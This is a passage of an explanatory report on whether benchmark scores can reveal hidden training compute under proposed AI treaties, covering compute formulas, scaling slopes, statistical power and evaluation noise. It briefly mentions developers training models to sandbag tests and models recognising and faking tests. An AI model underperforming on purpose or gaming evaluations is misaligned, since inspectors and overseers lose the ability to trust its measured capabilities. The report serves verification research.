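# The Smallest Difference in Training Compute That Capability Evaluations Can Detect

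## What it means to detect a difference in training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Several proposed international agreements on AI would cap it. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, and inspectors can count the chips that supply it. Suppose one party secretly trains a model with three times the compute that such a cap permits. Another party cannot enter the data centre or read the code, and can only ask finished models questions and score their answers. Could it detect the extra compute from those scores?

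A threefold difference in training compute is a realistic case to consider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. To detect a threefold difference, tests would roughly have to tell DeepSeek-V3 from a version of it trained within the cap.

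### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts only the active parameters.

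*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count that includes the operations the formula leaves out gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

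Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved. Across 23 models with both kinds of estimate, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Estimates also depend on what counts as training. Erben and colleagues would leave out experiments that the developer discarded, whereas the draft treaty's definition of a training run includes large searches over training settings. A claim that one model had 1.2 times the compute of another is therefore hard to interpret, even with access to the developer's records.

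### Why ratios, and why logarithms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Scaling laws help connect compute to scores by describing how a model's prediction error on unseen text falls as training grows. The reducible part of this error falls approximately as a power of compute, so each doubling of compute shrinks it by about the same proportion.

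Comparisons use the compute ratio, one model's training compute divided by the other's, because the same absolute increase matters less for a larger run. An extra 10^24 FLOP would double the compute of a run at the draft treaty's cap, but it would add under 3% to Llama 3.1 405B's, which is unlikely to be noticeable. Logarithms turn ratios into distances that can be added. On a base-10 scale, a tenfold increase is one unit and a threefold increase is 0.48 of a unit, regardless of the starting compute.

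Benchmark scores follow compute more loosely than prediction error does. Erben and colleagues, reviewing the evidence, conclude that compute predicts performance averaged over many tasks but is unreliable for a single task. Over the middle of a benchmark's range, a straight line is still a serviceable approximation for models of one kind:

score = a + s × log10(training compute)

The number s is the slope, the points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. It varies a good deal between benchmarks, and it approaches zero on a test that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. Subtracting one model's line from another's removes the constant a and leaves

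score difference = s × log10(compute ratio).

### False alarms, power and the smallest detectable ratio

Measured scores also depend partly on chance. A different but equally fair set of questions would have given different results, and the same questions might have given different results on another day. The standard error of the difference is the typical size of this chance variation in the gap between two models' scores.

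An inspector must decide how large a gap in scores to require before reporting a difference in training compute. Requiring a larger gap lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power of the test. The false-alarm rate is how often the inspector reports a difference when none exists. Power is how often the inspector reports a difference of a given size when it does exist.

A common convention sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting errors in either direction, and asks for 80% power. If chance errors follow a bell curve, the 5% rate means reporting a difference only when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar four times in five, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest detectable score difference, d, is then 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Putting d into the equation for the score difference and solving for the ratio gives

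minimum detectable ratio = 10^(d/s).

Take a made-up benchmark on which scores rise 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a comparison with a standard error of 1.5 points. Then d is 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 points, and the minimum detectable ratio is 10^(4.2/20), or about 1.6. A threefold surplus would be worth 9.5 points and would be hard to miss. Less favourable numbers change the picture quickly:

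| Slope (points per tenfold) | Standard error (points) | d (points) | Minimum detectable ratio | Chance of detecting a threefold surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 | over 99% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 89% |
| 20 | 4 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 66% |
| 10 | 4 | 11.2 | 13 | 22% |

Because d/s is an exponent, doubling the noise or halving the slope squares the ratio. In the last row, a threefold surplus in training compute would go undetected nearly four times in five, so a finding of "no difference" can be very weak evidence of equal compute.

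The 5% false-alarm rate is a convention from ordinary research, and it may be too lax for accusing a state of breaking a treaty. An inspector who ran 40 comparisons a year on compliant models would expect to make two false accusations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and requiring 95% power raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 4.9. The minimum detectable ratio would then rise from 1.6 to 2.3 in the table's first row, which is tolerable, and from 13 to more than 90 in the last row.

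A detectable difference in compute may be too small to matter. With enough questions, the standard error in the toy example might fall to 0.3 points, making 10% more compute detectable. But two reasonable ways of counting the compute used in the same run can differ by much more than 10%. Erben and colleagues consider even a factor of two modest, because regulators set compute thresholds a factor of ten apart.

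A surplus of training compute can matter even when it doesn't show up in benchmark scores. If two models both nearly max out a benchmark, a tenfold surplus could have no visible effect on the scores and still make a large difference to harder work that the benchmark leaves out. Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threefold surplus equals about nine months of growth. A party that exceeds a legal cap on training compute has broken the agreement even if the resulting model is mediocre.

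### Whose models, and what the tester knows

The formula assumes that the two models differ only in compute. How well that assumption holds depends on who built them and what the builders disclose.

Inferring a difference in training compute from a gap in scores works best when one developer trains two models with the same architecture, data and training methods but gives one of them more compute. Apart from chance, the extra compute is then the main explanation for the gap, and evaluations can detect quite small compute ratios.

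When the models come from different developers, the gap may also arise because one recipe gets more capability out of each operation, a property known as compute efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a developer whose methods are one year ahead gains as much as a developer that triples its compute. Asking more questions makes the size of the gap more certain but doesn't help identify its cause. If both developers honestly disclose their compute, though, an analyst can subtract the part of the gap that compute explains and attribute the rest to the recipes.

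A developer with something to hide removes that fixed point. It may understate the compute used to train a model it has released. It may also release a weaker model and keep its strongest secret, or train a model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. An inspector can still test a released model whose compute was understated, but has no scores for a model kept secret.

The party in the opening example would be in a good position to detect a difference if it had a reference model that the suspect had built with the same recipe and exactly as much compute as the cap allows, but a rival will rarely have such a model.

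### How proposed agreements would check compliance

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI rely on monitoring hardware rather than on evaluation scores. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents an early and influential design. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would sample chips and check that the training described in the transcript produces the saved snapshots, while supply-chain monitoring would prevent anyone from secretly accumulating chips. Shavit lists total training compute and benchmark performance as separate things a verifier could establish, and the compute figure would come from the record of the run.

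Later proposals keep this emphasis. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Seven call for on-site inspectors, seven for a registry of chip locations, and six for satellite surveillance. The comparison does not include capability tests, but its scope is hardware measures, so the omission is weak evidence of whether the proposals favor testing.

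Koopmanschap and Barten identify hidden capacity as the weak point. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about nine days. So if the cap were as low as 10^24 FLOP, a site that satellites might miss could easily use three times the allowed compute.

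Verification built into the chips may not solve the problem either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that expert opinion on using it between states ranges from the view that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it is impossible. A check that needed only the finished model would therefore be useful.

Capability evaluations have a narrower role in the proposals. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Under their treaty, inspectors would approve and monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and evaluations of the resulting models would be used to track improvements in methods and adjust the caps. The inspectors would already know how much compute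 each run used, and would learn about its efficiency from the scores.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise use evaluations to check that declared models have the properties an agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a test of weapons-related risk. They look for undeclared computing by other methods, which account for all the work done in known data centres and search for unknown ones. They doubt that testing public AI products could reveal undeclared computing, because such tests miss whatever a developer never releases, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the answers. They also warn that most verification methods rely on sampling and approximation, and so may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise, a limit similar to the minimum detectable ratio for evaluations.

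Erben and colleagues go further than the others and suggest using scaling laws to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A regulator could use these estimates to spot-check models whose declared compute is clearly below a threshold and, "in theory", to detect undeclared training. The estimate depends on an assumption about how efficient the developer's training recipe is, and a developer that is hiding compute has an incentive to claim that its recipe is very efficient.

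## How much scores rise with training compute

The smallest compute ratio a test can detect depends on the test's slope. The made-up benchmark above had a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. Most slopes researchers have measured on real benchmarks are lower, and they vary with the test, the range of compute and whose models they used.

### From training loss to test scores

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is a penalty for bad predictions: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues published the standard formula for it in 2022:

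L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the formula for training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses.

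Since compute is about 6ND, a developer can double it by multiplying both N and D by 1.41. Suppose, using round numbers similar to published fits, that both exponents are 0.3, E is 1.7 and the other two terms add up to 0.2. Doubling compute then shrinks each of these two terms by 10%, and the loss falls from 1.90 to 1.88, or about 1%. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 15.0% to 15.3%. Ten times the original compute would raise it only to 15.9%.

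A developer can measure such small changes in its own models by averaging the loss over millions of tokens. An outsider often can't see the model's probabilities, which are needed to calculate the loss. Even with access to them, a tester comparing models trained on different data has to choose a common text on which to measure the loss, and that choice can affect the comparison. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two text collections and found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which collection seemed to give better results on a question-answering test. So outside testers mostly work with benchmark scores.

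Scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A model with very little training guesses or fails nearly every question. With more compute it answers the easier questions, then most questions, until only a few hard ones remain. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If p is the share of correct answers, this formula makes the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2.

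On a logistic curve, the slope in percentage points at score p is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%. Chance variation also shrinks near the ends of the scale, but more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p). A test that could detect a compute ratio of 1.6 between models scoring around 50% could therefore detect only a ratio of about 3 or more between models scoring around 95%. Guessing and faulty questions narrow the useful range further, because the curve starts at 25% on a four-option test and mislabelled answers can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

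Scores rise more slowly with capability on a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty. *Methodology*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares two benchmarks of equal average difficulty. To go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a model needs to gain about 13 points on Epoch's general capability scale, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI's steeper curve makes it better at separating two similar models that score near the middle of its range, but no use for a much stronger or weaker pair.

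### Three measured slopes

The simplest estimate comes from plotting many models' scores against their estimated training compute. Denain (2025) did this for two benchmarks in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than chance, and some did worse because they mishandled the answer format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, they rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter. At these rates, doubling compute corresponds to a gain of 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 on MATH Level 5, and tripling it corresponds to gains of 5.7 and 8.1. Both trends omit many of the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, because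 Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

A more careful estimate separates the effect of compute from other reasons models differ. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds. Their regression gives each major developer and each of three release periods its own constant, so the slope reflects compute differences among models of similar origin and age. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. That would raise a corrected score of 50% to 69%, or one of 90% to 95%.

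Among 122 models from major developers, the slope was 1.10 for the half with less training compute and 0.47 for the half with more. The flattening of a logistic curve doesn't explain the drop, because log-odds already account for it. Inaccurate compute data might explain it, since the figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, and random errors in compute make a fitted slope too shallow. But if the drop is real, compute differences are hardest to detect among the largest models, where a treaty would most need to detect them.

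The third estimate uses many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The letters have new meanings here. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. No model has been tested on every benchmark, but enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks for a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change the fit, so Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

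The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version of this scale. Epoch now fits it with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fit uses no information about training compute, so the index does not assume that capability rises steadily with compute.

Ho and colleagues found that it does, approximately as

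C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm and b stands for the quality of the recipe. To keep b constant, they estimated k separately within three families of Meta's models, each with four models built by one recipe. They got 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, an average of 0.168. They could not explain the low value for Llama 3.1 and trusted it less than the others.

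### Converting the third slope into ECI points

The two models that anchor the ECI also appear on Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-5 at 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. The difference of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one original unit is worth about 23.8 ECI points. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303 and that of 2 is 0.693, which gives

tenfold compute: 0.168 × 2.303 × 23.8 ≈ 9.2 ECI points

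doubled compute: 0.168 × 0.693 × 23.8 ≈ 2.8 ECI points.

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a 90% interval of 156.4 to 161.5. Doubling training compute raises a score by about half the width of that interval.

The figure of 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute is rough. The three families' separate values of k give figures from 6.6 to 11. The upper anchor is also slightly uncertain. A comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the score of 150 for GPT-5 at high effort, the version that Ho and colleagues rated at 2.65. If the medium version is the right anchor and is somewhat less capable, each original unit corresponds to more than 23.8 points. Epoch has also changed both the data and the fitting method, so the current index may not be an exact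 rescaling of the original.

Current ECI scores can be used to check the conversion. Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on the same number of tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model took about ten times the compute of the 7-billion one. They score 113.6 and 98.4, a gap of 15 points, while the conversion predicts 11. Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times the compute of the 8-billion-parameter version and scores 13.6 points higher. That is 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the conversion predicts 6.6. Both gaps are larger than predicted, so the estimate of 9 may be a little low for the current index. But each comparison uses only two models, whose scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so these checks don't justify replacing the estimate.

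### One recipe or many

Ho and colleagues also fitted k to all the models with known compute, regardless of developer, and got 0.22 instead of 0.168, which is 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 9. The slope is steeper because developers have both used more compute and improved their training recipes every year, so a line fitted to all the models includes the gains from better recipes in the apparent effect of compute.

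Denain's slopes have the same problem, since they pool developers and dates. He notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with equal compute. The pooled slope could instead be too shallow if the best new recipes go mainly into small models, raising their scores relative to those of large models. Mertens and colleagues' adjustments for developer and period remove part of this bias, but a single constant per developer can't capture the large differences in efficiency that they found among models from the same company.

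Finding the smallest detectable compute ratio between models built the same way requires the slope within a model family. The pooled slope is steeper, so it would make the test look more sensitive than it is. It would also underestimate the difference in compute behind an observed score gap. For two models built the same way, a gap of 12 ECI points would imply a tenfold difference in compute on the pooled slope, but a twentyfold difference on the family slope.

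The pooled trend instead shows how much compute models with a given score have typically used. Testers can reasonably use it as a first estimate of the compute behind an unfamiliar developer's model, provided they compare that model with others of about the same date and account for the scatter around the line, which matters more for this purpose than the exact slope.

### Reasoning models

All three estimates rest largely or entirely on models that don't reason at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. The strongest model in the three Llama families has an ECI of 129, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has 162. Applying a slope of 9 to current frontier models therefore requires extrapolating more than 30 points beyond the data used to estimate it.

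Ordinary models and reasoning models need separate lines relating score to training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. The central estimate is about ten times as much, with a range from 1 to 100, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. A tester who inferred o1's training compute from a line fitted to ordinary models would overestimate it by roughly a factor of ten.

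There is less evidence on the slope among reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compares two models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times the training compute and scored higher across the range of inference budgets. It leads by 3.9 points on the ECI, or about 4 points per tenfold increase in training compute, which is less than half the Llama average. But this is only one pair, and the two models' 90% intervals overlap so much that the true slope could be near zero or well above 9.

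Inference compute complicates any such estimate, because a tester can raise a reasoning model's score by letting it generate more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, about 14 times as many as the roughly 111,000 needed by models with ten times the training compute. If the tester doesn't control the token budget, models with very different training compute can get the same score.

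The gain from extra tokens depends on the model as well as the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures how much success rates rise per tenfold increase in tokens once a model has begun to solve tasks. On hacking challenges and the research-level problems of FrontierMath, newer models clearly gain more from extra tokens than older ones. On the general knowledge test HLE and on HealthBench, there is almost no such trend. Even when two models have equal token budgets, the gap between their scores can therefore be large at one budget and small at another, so any slope for reasoning models must be reported with the token budget at which it was measured.

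### Whether scores scale predictably at all

Everything so far assumes that a benchmark has a stable slope. Lourie and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. They took the results of 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had given to a set of models in 2024, and sorted the tasks by how scores changed as training loss fell. Scores improved smoothly on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

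Small changes in the set-up could also alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but improved steadily in another team's. The two teams used different model architectures and numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

The 39% figure matters more for forecasting scores than for detecting differences in compute. Lourie and colleagues tested whether scores can be predicted from loss, not whether they rise with compute. They also classed sudden jumps as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. That is a serious problem for a developer forecasting its next model, but an inspector comparing two finished models doesn't need to forecast, and a sudden jump between them would make the difference easier to see. Tasks on which scores fall or fluctuate as models grow are still a real obstacle,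 and an inspector who picked tests without checking them would probably include several.

The most direct reply comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy, Q, straight from training compute, C:

−log Q = A/C^α

Researchers ran 130 training experiments and tested the models on twelve popular benchmarks, adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. For the main test, they fitted a formula that predicts scores directly from training compute to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on the arithmetic test GSM8K. They argue that predicting loss from compute and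 then scores from loss, as earlier work did, combines the errors of two fits.

This is good evidence that slopes are stable within one recipe, but the conditions were favourable. The benchmarks were well established, and the team excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, where results are noisiest, when fitting the formula. The largest models took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1/25 of the draft treaty's cap.

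Results on larger collections of tasks fall between the two positions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or decline. Across 66 tasks, logistic curves still predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.6 points, and a neural network trained on past results reduced this to 2.0. A typical error of 2 to 4 points is small compared with the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, but about as large as the effect of a doubling.

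Part of the irregularity may come from how answers are scored. A multiple-choice score records only whether the model's top answer is right, not how close the alternatives were. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues for this explanation and proposes smoother task-specific measures instead.

Across models from many developers, the best scores follow a more regular trend with training compute than typical scores do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. This score follows an S-curve as compute increases. The curve stayed nearly the same from one release period to the next on four of six benchmarks, but it kept moving up on MATH Level 5. Among models that have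 only been pre-trained, those trained with more compute quite often score lower than those trained with less.

The evidence supports using a slope only for the benchmark and training recipe it was measured with, not for a new test or a new developer's models. Averaging over many benchmarks helps, as Erben and colleagues also concluded.

### What an uncertain slope does to the detectable ratio

Moderate disagreement about the slope s produces large disagreement about the minimum detectable ratio, 10^(d/s). Suppose that the smallest detectable difference, d, is 4 ECI points, a value chosen only for illustration. The slopes above then imply:

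| Source of the slope | ECI points per tenfold | Minimum detectable ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, current ECI scores | 15 | 1.8 |
| All models pooled, Ho and colleagues | 12 | 2.1 |
| Average of three Llama families, Ho and colleagues | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 alone, Ho and colleagues | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| The gpt-oss pair | 4 | 10 |

The test would reliably detect the threefold surplus in the opening example if the slope were any of those in the first three rows, but not if it were either of those in the last two. More questions or repeated runs would lower d, but we still wouldn't know which row applies.

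Overestimating the slope also shifts the smallest detectable compute ratio more than underestimating it by the same amount. Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.2. If a test can detect a ratio of 1.6 at the central value, it can detect 1.4 at the top of the interval but only about 2.5 at the bottom.

Whether a gap in scores is real depends only on the noise, so a tester can be confident that two models built by one recipe differ in compute and still be unsure by how much. A 5-point ECI gap means a compute ratio of 2.9 if the slope is 11, and 5.7 if it is 6.6. Testers can fix this by training several models with the same recipe and known amounts of compute, then measuring the slope on the exact tests in use. Without such models, an inspector who promises to catch a compute surplus of a given size should base the promise on the lowest plausible slope.

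## Noise from the questions asked and the answers sampled

The minimum detectable ratio depends on the standard error of the score difference as well as the slope. Testers can roughly estimate this standard error before running the evaluation, using the number of questions and the scores they expect.

### Two sources of chance

Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. B may still be no better than A, because another 100 questions of the same kind might have put A ahead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this example to isolate question noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Most language models also have answer noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, because they pick each token partly at random.

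A result called the law of total variance says how the two combine. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Let p_i be the probability that a model answers question i correctly, and p the average of these probabilities over all questions. For one question drawn at random and answered once,

question variance = average of (p_i − p)²

answer variance = average of p_i(1 − p_i)

total variance = question variance + answer variance = p(1 − p).

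The total noise depends only on the average score, but its split between question noise and answer noise depends on how the successes are spread across questions. For example, a model that averages 50% has only question noise if it always solves half the questions and never solves the others, and only answer noise if it has an even chance of solving each one.

Real models fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, the question variance is 1/6 and the answer variance is 1/12, so two thirds of the total variance comes from the choice of tasks.

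### The error of a score and of a difference

A test score is an average over N questions. If the questions are independent, averaging divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N).

For a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, this is √(0.25/100), or 5 points. If A and B had each answered a separate set of 100 questions, their errors would be independent and their variances would add:

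standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 7.1 points.

The scores of two equally good models would then differ by 2 points or more about four times in five. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Comparing the models question by question

A tester can do much better by giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. In this paired comparison, a hard question pulls both scores down and mostly cancels out of the gap. The variance of the difference becomes

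Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov, is large when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions.

How strongly scores of 50 and 52 suggest that B is better therefore depends on how many questions the models disagree on. If they disagree on 50 of the 100 questions, with B right on 26 and A right on 24, the standard error of the difference is still 7.1 points. If they disagree on only ten, with B right on six and A right on four, it is 3.2 points. If B gets everything right that A does, plus two more, it is 1.4 points. Even this last result is weak evidence, because if two equally good models disagreed on two questions, one of them would get both right half the time.

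Wang measured paired errors across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On a 500-question test where both models score around 50%, that is 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 without pairing.

The rule follows from simple assumptions about question difficulty. Wang assumes that two similar models are equally likely to answer any given question correctly, and that these probabilities follow a particular U-shaped distribution, with many questions nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Under that distribution, question noise and answer noise each make up half of a single score's variance. Comparing the models on the same questions cancels the question noise but leaves the answer noise from both models, which adds up to the variance of one score. The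 rule underestimates the noise when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test, because their lucky guesses fall on different questions.

Pairing requires both models' results on every question, which published averages don't include. Often the averages don't have error bars either. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, most reports still treat a score as an exact measurement. Reported error bars may also be too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A gap of two reported standard errors would then be about one true standard error.

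### Averaging over repeated answers

Pairing removes shared question noise, and asking each question several times reduces answer noise. If a model answers each question K times and the tester averages the results, the variance of the score is

(question variance + answer variance/K)/N.

Wang applies both methods to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 points. If two such models are tested separately, the gap between their scores has to exceed 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, since each removes about half of the variance. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The remaining variance comes mainly from real differences in which problems are hard for each model.

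These figures are thresholds for reporting a difference and do not account for statistical power. With neither method, a true gap would have to be about 15 points to be detected four times in five; with both, it would have to be about 3 to 6 points.

The gains are largest for closely related models. Wang tested two models, both trained onward from the same starting point, on software tasks and found that the paired question error was only about a sixth of the answer error. Averaging 36 answers per task would have cut the total error to about a quarter of its original size. Two models built with the same recipe but different amounts of compute should also be fairly similar, though perhaps not as similar as this pair.

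Question noise matters even when both models answer the same fixed questions. A tester who only wants to know whether the models' expected scores on those questions differ needs to account only for answer noise. But a claim about compute requires concluding that one model is more capable in general, and two models trained with equal compute can be good at slightly different things, if only because their training started from different random values. The tester therefore has to consider whether the gap would persist on a new set of questions.

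A model's average score also rises with its consistency, which isn't quite the same as ability. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of solving each question and the other with a 90% chance. If each could answer many times and submit its most common answer, both would score 100%. So a large and statistically significant gap in average scores may reflect how reliably the models answer more than what they can solve.

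### How far repetition helps

Miller (2024) set out most of these methods a year earlier in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, including the limit on how much repeating questions can reduce the variance. Suppose the chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Question variance is then 1/12 and answer variance is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, which would lower the standard error by 42%.

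Miller applies the same assumptions to a paired comparison on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, where the two models' underlying chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. In Miller's calculation, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The calculation mistakenly uses a paired question variance of 1/9 where the assumptions give 1/12, and the corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the smallest detectable difference would be 5.7 points, and only more questions or a more similar pair of models could lower it further.

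Miller advises against reducing answer noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token. On a true-or-false test, this would turn a 55% chance of the right answer into 100%, and a 45% chance into 0. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this rounding triples the question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further runs can't reduce it. Wang measured a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the questions at temperature 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

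For questions that need no reasoning, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can use the probability of the right answer as the score. This removes all noise from sampling answers without changing the model's behaviour. It doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before answering.

### Why agents' runs diverge

An agent works on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such runs vary on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that each require a fix to a real software project. The study tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times on each task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

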